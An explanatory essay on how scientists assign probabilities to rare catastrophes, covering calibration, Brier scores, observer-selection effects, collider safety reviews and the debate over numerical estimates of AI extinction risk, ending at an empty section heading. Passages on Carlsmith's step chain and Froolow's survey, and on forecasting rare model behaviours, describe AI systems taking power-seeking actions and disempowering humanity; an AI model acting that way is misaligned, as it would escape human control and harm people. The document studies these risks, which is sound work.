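# How scientists judge the probability of rare, high-impact events

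## What it means to give a rare event a probability

Scientists estimate the probability of rare, high-impact events so that governments and companies can decide how much to spend on preventing or preparing for them. Volcanic eruptions, nuclear reactor accidents and pandemics are long-standing examples, and catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI) are a recent one. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017) asked a typical question in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*. They surveyed scientists at volcano observatories about how likely the volcano they worked on was to have a major eruption within the next 30 years. Respondents could answer "1 chance in N", choosing any N.

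Suppose a volcanologist gives a volcano a 1 in 10 chance of erupting within a 30-year period. The volcano will either erupt in that time or not, and neither outcome corresponds directly to a probability of 1 in 10. It therefore takes some work to understand what the volcanologist has claimed and how anyone could check whether the claim was good.

### Frequency and credence

One view is that a probability is a frequency. The probability of heads is the number of heads in a series of tosses divided by the number of tosses, and the probability that a driver has an accident is the share of similar drivers who had one. This works well for insurers, but it fails when there is only one case. Alan Hájek's *Interpretations of Probability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, whose frequency of heads is 0 or 1 even if the coin is fair. The same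 problem arises for the probability that a particular volcano will erupt in the next 30 years, because that period happens only once.

Some frequentists imagine repeating the trial without end and define the probability as the limit of the frequency. The mathematician Richard von Mises developed this view thoroughly and accepted its consequence that the phrase "probability of death" means nothing when applied to a single person. A volcanologist who agreed with him could not give a probability for a single eruption.

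The other reading makes the probability a credence, a person's degree of belief. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, defined it by way of bets. A credence of 1 in 10 in the eruption is a willingness to buy or sell, at a price of 10, a ticket that pays 100 if the volcano erupts. Nothing here requires a second volcano or a second run of the same 30 years, so anyone who wants a number for a one-off event has to take it as a credence. (Some philosophers hold that a single physical situation can have a propensity, of a definite strength, to turn out one way or another. Perhaps the magma chamber has one. Nobody can read it off an instrument, though, and the number on the form is still what a scientist believes about it.)

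Public bodies also use credences. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) set out the position of the European Food Safety Authority, which advises on food risks in the European Union. Its assessors can give a subjective probability for any well-defined question, and the number expresses their own uncertainty at the time of the assessment, since there is no single true uncertainty to discover. The question must be well defined because two volcanologists who agree about what is happening underground may still give different probabilities if they disagree about what counts as a major eruption.

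A credence usually starts from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in a defined set of comparable cases. If geologists have dated ten major eruptions in a volcano's last 3,000 years, the base rate is one per 300 years, which gives a probability of a little under 10% for a 30-year window. That estimate seems to come directly from the geological record, but new evidence can change it. Donovan and colleagues describe a volcano whose history gives a probability of 0.2 for an eruption in the next year, and which then has a seismic swarm, a burst of small earthquakes. The probability for the coming year is now higher than 0.2, but the count of past eruptions does not determine how much higher.

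A count of past swarms might settle the probability, if someone has kept one. But the count could cover this volcano alone, all volcanoes of the same type, or every volcano with instruments on it, and each would give a different figure. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of his own chance of living to 80, which depends on whether he counts himself among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors with two vowels in their surname. The problem is minor for a much-studied volcano, but it is most of the difficulty in giving a probability to an event with no obviously similar events to count.

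### Coherence, calibration and two kinds of expertise

A credence belongs to a person, but others can still criticize it. One way is to check whether the person's probabilities are coherent, meaning consistent with one another under the rules of probability. Suppose the volcanologist gives a probability of 1 in 5 to an eruption within 3 years and 1 in 10 to an eruption within 30 years. These probabilities are incoherent because any eruption within 3 years is also an eruption within 30, so the 30-year probability must be at least as high as the 3-year one.

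The mistake costs the volcanologist money if they will bet on those numbers. A bettor sells them a ticket for 20 that pays 100 if the volcano erupts within 3 years. The bettor then buys a ticket from them for 10 that pays 100 if it erupts within 30 years, and is now 10 ahead. If the volcano erupts within 3 years, the two payouts cancel. If it erupts after that but within 30 years, the bettor collects another 100, and otherwise neither ticket pays. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, observed in the 1920s that anyone whose credences break the rules of probability can be caught by one. Some incoherent answers are harder to spot, as in an example from Donovan and colleagues, where a scientist puts the chance of an eruption in the next 300 years at 1 in 10 but is also certain of one within 200.

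Coherent probabilities can still be poorly calibrated. A scientist could give a major eruption a probability of one in a million over 3 years and two in a million over 30, at a volcano that is already venting ash, and no bettor could make a Dutch book against those numbers. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events that a well-calibrated person gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. In Ramsey's example, a man concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. The best credence for him to have in that conclusion is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are in fact unwholesome.

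Checking calibration means sorting forecasts by the probability stated and counting. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, gives a small example with 64 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

This forecaster does well in the middle rows. In the top row, two of the eight events given a 0% chance happened, so 0% was wrong, but eight forecasts are too few to tell whether the right figure was 5% or 25%. Volcanologists rarely have even this much data. Donovan and colleagues point out that most of the events volcanologists care about are single events with no frequency data.

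Researchers distinguish substantive expertise, which is knowledge of the subject, from normative expertise, which is skill in turning that knowledge into coherent and calibrated probabilities. A volcanologist who can read a seismogram at a glance has substantive expertise, but the events they call "1 in 10" may not happen one time in ten. Donovan and colleagues found that most of their respondents gave inconsistent answers at some point. They also cite earlier work in which scores on knowledge tests did not correlate with calibration. Someone can also have normative expertise without knowing the subject, since a perfectly calibrated rain forecaster may know nothing about magma.

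### Keeping score

To compare forecasters, researchers usually boil a whole record down to one number. The commonest is the Brier score, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed for weather forecasts. In the form now usual for yes/no questions it is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the stated probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% on a day when it rains gets (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for that day. If the same forecaster says 10% the next day and it stays dry, that adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01, and the score over the two days is 0.05.

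In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.095. (His paper gives 0.19 because his formula counted both the error on "rain" and the error on "no rain".) Forecasting the base rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the forecaster evidently knew something about which occasions would be wet. The errors are squared so that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe, and a worse one if they round everything to 0 or 1 to look decisive.

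Forecasters can check probabilities of rain against outcomes because it rains often. Tornadoes are much rarer, which makes forecasts of them harder to judge. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) discusses Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps, who issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" in the spring of 1884 and got over 96% of them right. Because the base rate of tornadoes was a little under 2%, someone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley still had skill, since 28 of his 100 tornado forecasts came true, about 15 times as many as expected by chance. The percentage of correct forecasts doesn't reflect this skill because nearly all the correct forecasts were for days without tornadoes.

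Finley had 51 tornadoes to work with, but a forecaster of rarer disasters may have no events at all. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 100 comparable questions about such a disaster, and it never happens. One gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 every time and the other gave 1 in 100, a tenfold difference that would matter a great deal to anyone budgeting for the disaster. If the questions are independent, the chance of seeing no events is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90, under the lower estimate and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, under the higher one. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by only about 2.5 to 1. Anyone who thought beforehand that the higher estimate was three times as likely to be right should still slightly favour it.

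The Brier scores, 0.000001 and 0.0001, don't help either, because both look perfect. It would take about 330 questions without a disaster to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower estimate. A single disaster among the first hundred would shift the odds to about 4 to 1 in favour of the higher estimate.

Collecting a hundred comparable questions is also difficult. If each question covers 30 years, it requires either a hundred volcanoes or 3,000 years at one volcano. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) treat slow feedback as a central obstacle in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for forecasting threats to the human species. They add that even experienced professionals need practice at judging probabilities below 1%.

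In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters. The first always states the true probability, and the second does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first forecaster needs to answer on the order of a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy.

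The estimate of a trillion questions depends heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck on the ordinary questions swamps the small difference between the forecasters on the rare ones. If both answer the same questions, the luck on the ordinary ones cancels, and by the same arithmetic about 80,000 questions would be enough, with about 800 of them on events rarer than 1 in 100. That is still far more than anyone's record on catastrophes will ever contain.

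### From many past cases to none

Scientists must rely more on judgement when they have fewer events to count. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, based on methods that range from counting past events to argument alone.

Asteroid impacts are among the easiest rare events to give a probability. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how their frequency falls as their energy rises. They can then extend the curve to impacts larger than any observed, and separately estimate the energy at which the damage becomes global. AI as Normal Technology stresses that this method works because the system is purely physical.

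Eruptions and severe reactor accidents provide few cases, and two competent people can count them differently. Beard and colleagues report that one widely cited estimate for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and that volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. Researchers can interpret the geological record differently even before they calculate a probability from it. The probability of a solar storm on the scale of the Carrington event of 1859 is no easier to estimate. A researcher who compared his own estimate with a colleague's concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

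When the record of past events is short, researchers can assume that event sizes follow a particular mathematical distribution, fit it to the small events, and use it to estimate the chance of an enormous one. The estimate depends heavily on which distribution they choose. Some researchers have assumed a power law for deaths from biological attacks, while others have assumed an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. An exponential tail falls much faster than a power-law tail, so the same small events can make a giant one look conceivable under a power law but virtually impossible under an exponential distribution.

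Scientists can also break the event into steps. Reactor meltdowns are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of each step given the steps before it. Martin Hellman, whose work Beard and colleagues review, used four such steps to estimate the chance of a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. This method can produce a probability for something that has never happened, but the estimate will be poor if the analyst overlooks a route to disaster or treats two failures as independent when they share a cause.

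An AI catastrophe has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor consider proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. They find that none of these bears on whether anyone will develop superintelligent systems or lose control of them. They grant that other hazards have the same problem to a lesser degree, since no reference class is ever simply the correct one. People who dispute their policy conclusion still agree that there are no past cases.

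Some of the evidence about AI can still come from counting, if the events counted are smaller than a catastrophe. A developer tests a language model on a limited number of queries, but the public may then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a model produces some harmful behaviour in response to each test query. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers can extend the trend to volumes they have not tested. Their forecasts held across up to three orders of magnitude, such as from a thousand queries to a million, for behaviours such as assisting with dangerous chemical synthesis or taking power-seeking actions. This is good evidence about how likely a model is to produce a harmful response, but test queries cannot measure what happens afterwards,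 which depends on people and institutions.

Karger and colleagues propose early-warning indicators, which are questions that resolve within a few years and should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome but weakly with one another. In 2015, for instance, experts nominated three early signs of a future in which AI has badly disrupted white-collar work by about 2040. Forecasters can earn a proper score on these questions. But nobody can yet check how well the indicators correlate with the outcome, so choosing them requires judgement.

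Beyond that, researchers have theoretical arguments about how very capable systems would behave and the credences of people who have studied the matter. They can report these credences individually or pool them. In most of science, an investigator's starting probability matters little because the data soon outweigh it. But Beard and colleagues observe that the evidence on existential risks is so sparse that the starting probability has a disproportionate influence on the answer.

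## Arguments about whether unprecedented events can be given a probability

Researchers can set an upper limit on the probability of an unprecedented event by counting the occasions on which it could have happened but didn't. They have also calculated probabilities from physical theory, or by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a scenario. All of these methods can give badly wrong estimates, and some critics think that none of them can produce a usable probability of human extinction from AI.

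### What a clean record rules out

Drug regulators face this problem all the time. A company gives a new drug to 300 patients, none of them suffers liver failure, and the regulator wants to know how common liver failure could still be. If its probability is p for each patient, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p so large that this chance would be under 5%. The limit is where

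(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 300 patients, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool drug trials, recommends 3/n for samples of more than 30. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets out the exact formula for small trials. With 10 patients, the exact formula gives 26%, while 3/n gives 30%.

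If nobody in a trial of n patients has a particular side effect, 3/n is an upper limit on its frequency, not an estimate of it. A trial of 300 patients with no cases of liver failure gives a limit of 1% for liver failure, and the same limit for any other event that didn't occur, such as being hit by a meteorite. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using 3/n as the frequency of side effects not seen in trials can make them look more common than they are.

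A short record also rules out very little. The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear war. If each year counts as a comparable trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the annual probability is about 3/80, or just under 4%. At 4% a year, a nuclear war within a century would be about 98% likely. Hardly anyone believes the risk is higher than that, so the limit settles almost none of the disagreement about it.

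Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied similar reasoning to a much longer record, the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. An annual extinction probability above 1 in 87,000 would have given the species less than a 10% chance of surviving that long. Above 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. If the record covers the whole genus *Homo*, about two million years, the limit of 1 in 87,000 falls to 1 in 870,000.

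These limits apply only to dangers that were present throughout, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they offer no similar guarantee about nuclear or biological warfare, which our ancestors didn't face. For very capable AI, there is little record so far. Years of using weaker systems without a catastrophe are comparable trials only if stronger systems would fail in the same ways and at the same rate, which people dispute.

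### Records kept by survivors

Unlike a case of liver failure in a drug trial, human extinction would leave nobody to record it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that this undermines any inference from the Earth's survival to its safety. One of their cases was vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Even if it sterilized a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, anyone alive to consider the risk would live in a region it had missed and would find no record of it there.

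Tegmark and Bostrom looked instead for evidence that people could have seen whether or not a catastrophe had happened. Astronomers could tell from its gravity if a planet such as Mars had collapsed into a black hole, and none of the planets has in 4.6 billion years. Vacuum decay needs a different test because nobody would see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed earlier. If destruction were frequent, few regions would last long enough to produce observers on planets that formed late, so nearly all observers would live on early ones. They calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that a planet's location suffers such a catastrophe less than about once in a billion years.

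Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the same bias undermines their own limit. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as acquiring language or writing, before anyone could date fossils. If, on average, this step takes a million years and extinction comes after a thousand, nearly every such species dies out before it has scientists. The rare species that survives long enough must have passed the step quickly, so its scientists would typically find a record of only about a thousand years, whereas human scientists found one of 200,000 years. In this model, correcting for the bias never raises the limit by as much as a factor of two.

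The correction would be much larger if the step took a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years. Every surviving species would then have a survival record at least that long, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible because chance plays a part in nearly all biological and cultural change. Their limit also fits the extinction rates of other mammals, which don't depend on whether humans survived.

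Selection can distort the record of smaller catastrophes too. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) suggests that only an impact within a narrow range, like the asteroid strike at the end of the age of dinosaurs, would have cleared the way for humans. If so, people who count large impacts in their own past are not looking at a random sample. This problem does not arise for accidents that leave plenty of witnesses, such as reactor meltdowns.

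### When the argument may be wrong

Physicists can sometimes calculate a probability from theory without any record of similar events, and their answers can be extremely small. Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, according to the legal study *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explained why nobody should adopt such a number directly as their degree of belief.

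Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. Applying this on the right-hand side gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The reader's probability should be

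P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The reader's answer is a thousand times higher than the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. It would still be one in a million if the report had called the catastrophe impossible.

A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported. Ord and colleagues accept this but point out that when the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. The same correction would hardly matter for an event with a probability of 10%.

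Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation, and give examples of errors in each to show that mistakes are common. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model neglected lithium-7's contribution. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. One statistical study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals get.

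A retraction rate in biomedicine is a weak guide to the chance of a fatal flaw in a physics argument, but it is at least a measurement. P(X|not A) is harder to pin down. It is roughly what someone would believe about the catastrophe if nobody had made the argument, and the answer depends heavily on it. The following table keeps the report's figure at one in a billion:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Resulting probability |
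|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |

This dependence also means that the formula doesn't rule out every action. No plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to the destruction of the world, although nobody can prove that dropping one won't cause it. Ord and colleagues observe that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take reports at face value, the probability in the one-in-a-billion example is still about one in ten million.

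### The dispute over colliders

Ord and colleagues took their test case from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists examined whether it could produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. One influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the probability of a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk.

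Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had ignored observer selection. After correcting for this, they still found the risk of a collider disaster to be very low. They argued that natural collisions should trigger the same kind of disaster at least a thousand times as often as colliders would, so a natural rate below one per billion years implies an annual risk from colliders below one in a trillion (10⁻¹²). Ord and colleagues replied that this number depends on a complicated model of how planets form.

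The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN raised the same worries at higher energies. CERN's first review, in 2003, found no danger from microscopic black holes because they should evaporate almost at once. Theorists had meanwhile proposed using colliders to test whether black holes do evaporate, so critics asked what would happen if they didn't. CERN commissioned a second review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), by Ellis, Giudice, Mangano and two colleagues.

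The review's main argument is that collisions like those in the LHC have already happened naturally without destroying the Earth. Cosmic rays with at least the energy of LHC collisions have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass through the Earth, whereas one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues drew on a longer paper by Mangano and Steven Giddings to address this difference. Nearly all physicists expect microscopic black holes to decay. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays and would have suffered any harm long ago. Stable, neutral black holes might pass through the Earth, but not through white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. Any that could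 grow fast enough to threaten the Earth would already have destroyed such stars, but astronomers still observe old ones.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each argument covers the case in which the previous one fails, but they didn't think it was enough. The destruction of the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so keeping expected deaths to at most 1,000 requires a probability of destruction below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the whole safety case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of destruction given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no argument for such a low figure and called for a further assessment by people from several disciplines.

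Ellis and colleagues gave a reason for a low figure, although they didn't express it as a probability. They knew of no consistent theory in which black holes were stable, neutral and able to consume matter dangerously. The cosmic-ray argument can also hold despite quite large mistakes. If the count for the Earth were a thousand times too high, cosmic rays would still have produced the equivalent of 100 LHC programmes on Earth. Many serious flaws in the arguments would therefore leave the Earth just as safe. The remaining worry is a single error that invalidates all the arguments, and nobody has a good way to estimate its probability.

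The wording of the LHC safety review was harder to defend than its physics. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the dispute over the collider's safety, contrasts the review with the Giddings and Mangano paper behind it. Giddings and Mangano conceded that they could not guarantee that, in every scenario, the Earth would trap black holes made by cosmic rays, but the review concluded that black holes from the LHC "present no conceivable danger". No argument can support that conclusion, because any argument might contain a mistake.

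The LHC began colliding protons in 2009 and has harmed nobody, but the case for its safety still rests on the physics. About a dozen years of operation would, on their own, rule out only annual risks above roughly 22%, and no one would have been left to record a catastrophe.

### Multiplying the steps

Researchers have much less theory to work with for AI, so they have tried splitting the path to catastrophe into steps. In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power against human wishes, Joseph Carlsmith divided the path to an existential catastrophe before 2070 into six steps. He multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, and later raised his estimate to about 10%.

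Froolow, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, adapted Carlsmith's steps and put them to 42 people interested in AI risk. The questions took for granted that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, and set no deadline. "Aligned" systems are those that pursue what people intend. The average answers were:

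| Step, assuming the ones above it | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
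| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Answer when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

Critics of such chains say that they make the estimate too low. The blogger titotal gives an example in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each, and multiplied them, but Trump won the nomination. According to titotal, the most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%.

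A chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome, and people may be reluctant to assign very high probabilities to steps that warrant them. In a six-step chain, lowering each step's probability from 95% to 80% reduces the overall probability from 74% to 26%.

These objections don't make it wrong to break a scenario into steps. As titotal says, events that need several things to happen are less likely, and people who forget this overrate outsiders who briefly lead the polls. The same bias can also make safety seem too unlikely. Someone could say that a good outcome requires developers to notice a problem, fix it in time and persuade their rivals to do the same, then multiply the probabilities of those steps to get a low probability of safety. In Froolow's survey, multiplying the steps gave lower probabilities than asking people directly, as the critics would predict, but only by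 about a fifth to a quarter. Nobody knows which estimates were more accurate.

The numbers that go into the chain matter more. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on modified influenza viruses starts a pandemic. Both came from multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

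Froolow's own argument concerns uncertainty about each step. Suppose there are three steps, and each has a probability of either 90% or 10%, with no way to tell which. The average for each step is 50%, and the product of the averages is 12.5%. But one low step is enough to make the whole product low. If the steps are independent, there is only a 1 in 8 chance that all three are at 90%, which would make the risk 73%. Half of the time, at least two are at 10% and the risk is below 1%.

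Froolow used this principle to build distributions from the survey answers. He concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, with a best estimate of 1.6%, even though multiplying his respondents' average answers gives 18.7%.

The two results don't conflict. In the three-step example the average risk is still exactly 12.5%, and someone who has to act without knowing which case they are in should use that figure. As long as the steps are independent, the uncertainty changes the typical case but not the average. Froolow's 1.6% is therefore a poor replacement for the higher figure when deciding how much to spend on safety. His advice that funders should pay for research into which steps have low probabilities is sounder, since that research could greatly raise or lower the estimate.

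### The case against numbers for AI extinction

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. They can appeal to similar past cases, deduce the probability from a model that both sides trust, or ask the sceptic to trust their judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for the probability of extinction from AI.

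Some argue that past cases can't help because AI has no suitable reference class. A little data on related events would not make this method reliable, as an example from titotal shows. Researchers fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in 50 years. The data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds seven more. If the curve bent down very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

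Narayanan and Kapoor note that some researchers have modelled how much computation AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain. These models rest on much shakier assumptions than asteroid forecasts do, and they don't cover whether people would keep control of AGI.

The remaining option is to rely on a forecaster's judgement, which people usually trust because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill carries over to a question so unlike those the forecaster has answered before. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing. Forecasters also disagree by a factor of 100 or more even after months of discussion. A model wouldn't settle the matter, because no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. Ord and colleagues left the same gap in their formula.

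Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. They add that under some scoring rules, the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens is unlimited, which encourages forecasters to choose the top of their range.

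The scoring argument is weaker than the selection argument. Someone who thinks the probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million should have a credence of about 1 in 200, which is near the top of that range. A good scoring rule rewards that answer because it is correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a democratic state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would place a heavy burden on some people because of a probability estimate that nobody can justify to them. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as research, or to companies using the forecasts. When they reissued the essay in 2026, they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that current estimates were no more rigorous than those of 2024. They added that quantifying forecasts is generally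 good, and that they were mainly addressing policymakers, who might assume the numbers came from a validated method.

### Why people give numbers anyway

One reply is that governments cannot avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose officials weigh costs against expected benefits and reject a $10 billion safety rule that would prevent a catastrophe whose harm they value at $1,000 trillion. They are acting as though the catastrophe's probability is below 1 in 100,000. Beard and colleagues similarly think that setting priorities and trading one risk against another require quantification. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves remark that governments have to prioritize and don't worry much about alien invasion, a choice that is hard to explain without saying that an invasion is very improbable.

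This argument shows less than its defenders sometimes suggest. Officials who reject the rule imply only that they think the probability is below a certain level, and if they reject it because it violates someone's rights, they imply nothing about the probability.

Another reply is that people also make forecasts when they use words instead of numbers. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a direct response to Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the examples of calling a risk "negligible" and saying there is "no chance" of it. One official may take "negligible" to mean 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in a billion, so they can agree on the word without noticing that their estimates differ by a factor of a million. The essay recommends paying less attention to the exact distribution of forecasts and asking policymakers how much risk they are willing to accept.

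Refusing to use a number can also favour one side. A government that acted only on validated probabilities would spend money on protection against asteroids, where experts put the annual chance of a large impact at about one in a billion, and nothing on dangers too new to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend this, and want policymakers to use other kinds of evidence and remember that some dangers may be unknown. But a policymaker who has heard only that the estimates are worthless may well treat the risk as zero.

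A rough number can be worse than none. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still rule out 10 and 20 billion, and titotal agrees that a guess within those bounds conveys something. The probability of extinction has no such bounds, so a guess can be wrong by almost any factor. Knowing nothing about an event doesn't justify giving it a middling probability either. titotal gives the example of a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in 50 years at 5%, because anything lower would sound overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. titotal concludes that estimates of extinction risk are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

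Researchers who want numbers disagree about how much the numbers matter. Beard and colleagues scored the available methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility and usefulness, and found no best one. The easiest methods often did badly, including the doomsday argument, a way of estimating how long humanity will last by assuming that people alive today hold a typical place in human history. Depending on the version, the resulting chance of human extinction ranges from below 2.5% within 5,100 years to 20% within a century.

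Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, replied that decision-makers often care less about the number than about the analysis behind it and what that analysis can teach them. He also saw a trade-off between a method's rigour and its ease of use. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted the trade-off but thought the field was doing badly enough that it could improve on both.

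Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has validated a method for estimating the probability of extinction from AI. To conclude that governments should set the estimates aside, they must also assume that officials have to be able to justify a probability to the people burdened by the resulting policies, and that officials can choose sensibly without one. Their opponents must show that the estimates are at least loosely related to the truth and that policymakers won't mistake them for measurements.

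How much a disagreement about probability matters depends on the policy. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of an event at 10% and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. If a small precaution is justified at any probability above 1 in 100,000, both forecasters support it and officials don't have to choose between them. If a ban on open models is justified only when the probability is above 1%, the forecasters give opposite advice, and officials have no track record or tested model they can use to choose between them.

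## Risk estimates that scientists made and what became of them

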